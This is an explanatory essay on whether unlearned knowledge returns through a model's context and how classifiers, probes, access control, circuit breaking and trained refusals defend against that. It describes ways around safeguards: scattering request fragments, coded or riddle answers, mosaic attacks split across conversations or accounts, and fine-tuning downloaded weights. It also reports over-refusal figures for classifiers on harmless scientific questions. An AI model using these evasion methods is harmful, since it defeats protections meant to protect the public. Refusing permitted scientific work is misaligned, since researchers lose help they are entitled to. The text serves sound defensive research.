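Someone who has downloaded the weights works without that supervision and can fine-tune the model, paste in documents, or do both. The developer can't recall the copy. O'Brien and colleagues tried the two attacks together, and none of their defences withstood the combination. Circuit breaking had kept filtered models from using a hazardous abstract in the prompt, but not after an attacker had fine-tuned them.

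Hutson and colleagues sort the methods by the opponent each assumes. Suppressing outputs assumes a cooperative user, and approximate unlearning assumes an opponent with limited resources. They consider only exact removal credible if the model itself is leaked. They are right about private records, provided no other copy remained in the training data, because the weights then contain nothing of the record for a thief to extract. But exact removal is not enough for a dangerous capability, since a thief who has the relevant papers can give them to the model.

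## What can prevent knowledge from returning through the context?

A company that hosts a model can make ununlearning much harder by checking the model's inputs and outputs and by controlling which documents the model can look up. Both measures depend on software outside the model, so neither protects downloaded weights. Circuit breaking and trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can undo them.

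### Where a filter can sit

A filter of this kind is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that judges whether a text is acceptable. The company can use it to check the user's prompt, the pages that a search tool returns, or the model's answer. Suppose a publisher has promised that its assistant will not reveal where Tomas Verhelling, the invented author from Ghent, was born. A prompt filter could block an employee's question about his birthplace, a retrieval filter could drop his contract from the search results, and an answer filter could block a reply that names the city. The retrieval filter disrupts the least work because the assistant can still use the other files, but it doesn't check a contract that the employee pastes into the prompt.

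Shumailov and colleagues consider such filters necessary alongside unlearning and add that the filters must keep working for as long as the model is in use.

Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. An attacker could scatter fragments of a request through a harmless text and have the model reassemble them, or have the model answer in riddles and substitute names that made no sense without the prompt. Answers about a pasted document are also hard to judge without the prompt, even when nobody is hiding anything, since "the second one" could refer to a wine or a virus.

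Their solution is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks each new stretch of the answer together with everything before it. This took 50% more computing than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they split the work into two stages. A check that needs little computing runs on all traffic, and one that needs more runs only on suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed. If $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, the probe's score during training is an average over the last 16 tokens:

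$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(W^\top\psi_{t-k}+b\right).$$

Training sets $W$ and $b$ so that harmful exchanges score high. The averaging keeps a single odd word from raising an alarm. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

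OpenAI's first stage checks the topic, for example whether the content concerns biology, so it will send almost every pasted virology paper to the second stage, whoever pastes it. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get around the safeguards, so an ordinary question about the same paper may pass. The security company NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that monitor activations and can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether to continue.

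### What filters catch and whom they block

To test the systems, Anthropic had people search for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The first row of the table is for their own rebuild of the 2025 design.

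| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In about 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to beat than the others. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody had found an attack that got all eight answers from the two-stage system without the probe either, until experts outside the paid programme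 did so with considerable effort and automated tools.

The best probe alone let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed when tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. Recorded attacks cannot adapt to a new defence, so live attackers may do better. The researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, which is far shorter than a prompt that contains a whole book.

Neither test involved a model that had lost the knowledge. The classifier has more to detect when someone pastes in a hazardous paper than when someone asks a short question, but scientists also paste in papers.

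Anthropic's original system increased compute by about 23%. If the rebuilt version added a similar amount, the final system adds less than 1%. False alarms on ordinary traffic are rare. The original system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, and the final one would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. These rates are not fully comparable because a conversation can contain several queries.

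An average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often biologists' requests are flagged, since most people ask about other things. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sends flagged requests to an older model. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* cites early company figures showing that the classifier acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Yet in a small independent test by seconds0 in June 2026, it blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%.

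That test measured one setting of a classifier that Anthropic can change at any time. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that, by July, Anthropic claimed the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 would trigger 85% less often. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the trigger rate fell from 42% to 5%. A low false-alarm rate is only useful if the filter still catches attacks, so a developer needs to publish both the false-alarm rate and the share of attacks caught for the same setting, and to report them separately for people who work in the protected field.

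### What no filter can guarantee

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that whether a text is permissible can depend on context that the filter lacks. Suppose a user tells the model to replace city names with fruit names, using "pear" for Ghent. The model then answers a question about Verhelling's birthplace with "pear". A filter that checks only the answer cannot detect that the word means a city.

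Their general result covers every possible code. Let $\Sigma^n$ be all texts up to length $n$, and $P$ the ones that the filter permits. Assume that the model can apply any reversible code on request, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden in code if the user can decode it. Now suppose that the filter permits some text $x$ and forbids some text $y$. There is always a reversible code that turns $y$ into $x$, and the user might know it, so the filter would have to forbid $x$ as well. This contradicts the supposition, which leaves only

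$$P=\varnothing\quad\text{or}\quad P=\Sigma^n.$$

A filter that checks only answers, with no information about which codes its users know, can therefore give a guarantee only if it blocks everything or nothing. The proof does not show how often a practical filter will fail. It also covers codes that are useless to an attacker. A code that turns one sentence about the weather into a complete recipe must contain the recipe, so anyone who has the code doesn't need the model. To learn something new, the user needs a general method such as a cipher, and the model has to apply it while still doing the task correctly. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other.

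The strict result also does not apply to a filter that checks the prompt and answer together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Filtering prompts is difficult in its own way because instructions can amount to a computer program. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every program, from its text, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but antivirus developers struggle with a practical version of the same problem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues have since found further computational obstacles to filtering harmful prompts.

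A user can also avoid codes and collect a forbidden whole from permitted parts. If the forbidden text $w$ consists of parts $e_1,\dots,e_n$ arranged in a structure $S$, so that

$$w=S(e_1,\dots,e_n),$$

the user can ask for each part in a separate conversation. For example, someone who knows that Verhelling was born in the capital of his father's home province can ask in one conversation which province the father came from, and in another what the capital of East Flanders is. Neither answer mentions Verhelling's birthplace.

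Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack. In principle it works even if the model is limited to two answers, because the user can extract a text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 requests, which any provider could notice.

A mosaic attack requires the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Beginners usually lack this knowledge, so mosaic attacks mostly help people who already understand the subject. They also take time. NTI's *Risky Business* cites OpenAI research that found weaponizing a biological agent would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions. A provider that compares requests from the same account might notice the pattern, though a careful attacker could divide the questions among several accounts or companies.

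A provider could be certain that removed knowledge will not return if it allowed only prompts and answers that it had approved in advance, and checked every combination. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model would then be little more than a large lookup table. *Position* (2024), a later version of their argument, proposes rules about the form of a text as a first step towards guarantees, because a program can check form more easily than meaning.

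### Filtered training data with circuit breaking

A developer can also make the model worse at using supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to models trained on filtered data because the two methods have different weaknesses. Circuit breaking alone resisted prompts with sixteen solved example questions better than filtering alone, but filtering alone resisted automatically optimised prompts better on average. Models with both safeguards resisted the solved examples better than models with filtering alone.

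The improvement was largest on the open-book questions because circuit breaking disrupted the models' reading of the abstract. The combined models also held up better against attacks that directly altered their activations. Such attacks require access to the model's internals.

Filtering the training data takes little computing compared with the training itself. It took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, and they put the classifier's share at 0.83% of the computing used to train the model. The greater drawback is for people who use the model, because circuit breaking restricts scientists and attackers equally, whereas a filter on a hosted service can treat them differently.

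This combination works best against an attacker who can write prompts and supply documents but doesn't retrain the model. That includes most people who use a hosted service and anyone who downloads a model and runs it unchanged.

### Control over the model's sources

For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues propose a filtered model with a separate database for trusted users. Software then has to check whether an account has permission to open the database, which it can do far more reliably than decide whether a paragraph is dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access control, an approach from computer security. The provider decides which users and sources to trust, and prevents untrusted ones from reaching protected documents or tools. Within those limits, it doesn't need to judge every sentence.

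For this to work, the assistant must have only the permissions of the person using it. If Verhelling's publisher lets its contracts department but not its marketing department read his contract, an assistant with access to all the company's files would give marketing staff a way to read it. The assistant's saved notes need the same permissions as the files they are based on, or a summary it wrote for a lawyer may later reach someone who isn't allowed to read those files.

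Source control cannot stop people from pasting in their own copy of a document. It also does little if the assistant can search the open web, unless the provider restricts the search to approved sites or filters the results. It therefore works best for material that is hard to find elsewhere, such as unpublished records.

Rathi and Radford suggest instead giving the public the filtered model and trusted users a version with full knowledge. They think a developer could produce the full version fairly efficiently by training the missing material back into the filtered one. An expert would probably prefer it to a database, because current models often miss details when they have to learn a subject from documents in the prompt. But the developer would then have to protect weights that contain all the knowledge it had filtered out. Both arrangements also require someone to decide who is trustworthy,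 which may exclude a capable researcher at a small institution.

### Training a model to decline

A developer can also train the model to refuse questions about a subject, even if the prompt explains it. This seems harder for a model that never learned the subject, because it has to recognise what to refuse. Rathi and Radford took their largest models with medical content filtered out of the training data, trained them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

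The result depended on the filtering method. With individual medical words replaced by a placeholder, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. With whole documents removed, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford suspect that the successful model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Such a model can refuse questions about a whole missing field but has trouble telling its subfields apart. For example, their filtered models were worse at distinguishing texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to refuse questions about weapons but answer questions about vaccines would need it to make a finer distinction.

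These tests used only questions, so the refusals might not hold if the prompt included a textbook chapter. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor in tests, but it also refused more harmless ones. Although its resistance to misuse improved overall, it became slightly more susceptible to harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that a business places before the conversation. This suggests that context can still weaken a trained refusal.

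Shumailov and colleagues add that the developer must anticipate which tasks to forbid, and that mosaic attacks would probably defeat trained refusals too. A refusal can also reveal information. If a model discusses nineteen chemical recipes but declines to discuss the twentieth, the user learns which one is worth pursuing. A model that refused the whole topic would reveal less, but it would also refuse to help more students and chemists.

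### Why released weights are different

Filters and source control work only while prompts and answers pass through the provider's computers, so they don't apply when somebody downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. Even a linear probe, which uses the model's own activations, is separate software that the new owner can leave out.

The effects of data filtering, circuit breaking and trained refusals remain in a downloaded copy, at least until its owner retrains it. But no safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A developer who plans to release weights should therefore assume that a determined user who has the right documents can get the model to read them, and should judge the release by how much the model could then help.

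### Serving readers while blocking attackers

The strictest filter would block every document about a removed subject, including those that doctors, teachers and safety researchers need help with. A provider can block fewer of these users by choosing a rule that separates most attackers from most other people. Anthropic, for example, lets people look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because searching compiled programs is, as thezvi notes, more often an attacker's technique. This rule still blocks some defenders who need to examine compiled programs. There is no equally simple rule for biology, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may paste in the same paper and ask the same first question.

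Passing a flagged request to a weaker model, as with Fable 5, is gentler than refusing it, but it is safe only if the weaker model cannot give dangerous help either. Providers have less reason to block pasted text when it contains personal records. An unlearning method that includes Peng and colleagues' context term lets people use their own documents, so the provider can filter only the records that a user has no right to see.

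Unlearning and data filtering still help when a provider has good filters. One question that slips past the filter may be enough to get an answer from a model that has the knowledge. If the knowledge has been removed, the attacker must also find the right text and get it past the filter, and the model has to work through it. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model would need to reason at length about a subject it had not learned, which would give a classifier much more text to examine. A probe can also still work after removal. In their experiments, a probe identified medical words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

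Removing knowledge adds less protection the more easily an attacker can replace it, so it adds least for a fact that one search would find. Testers could measure the added protection by attacking a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with its classifiers on and off. Providers can arrange such tests, since OpenAI has already let the UK AI Security Institute switch off selected safeguards while testing protections against biological misuse.
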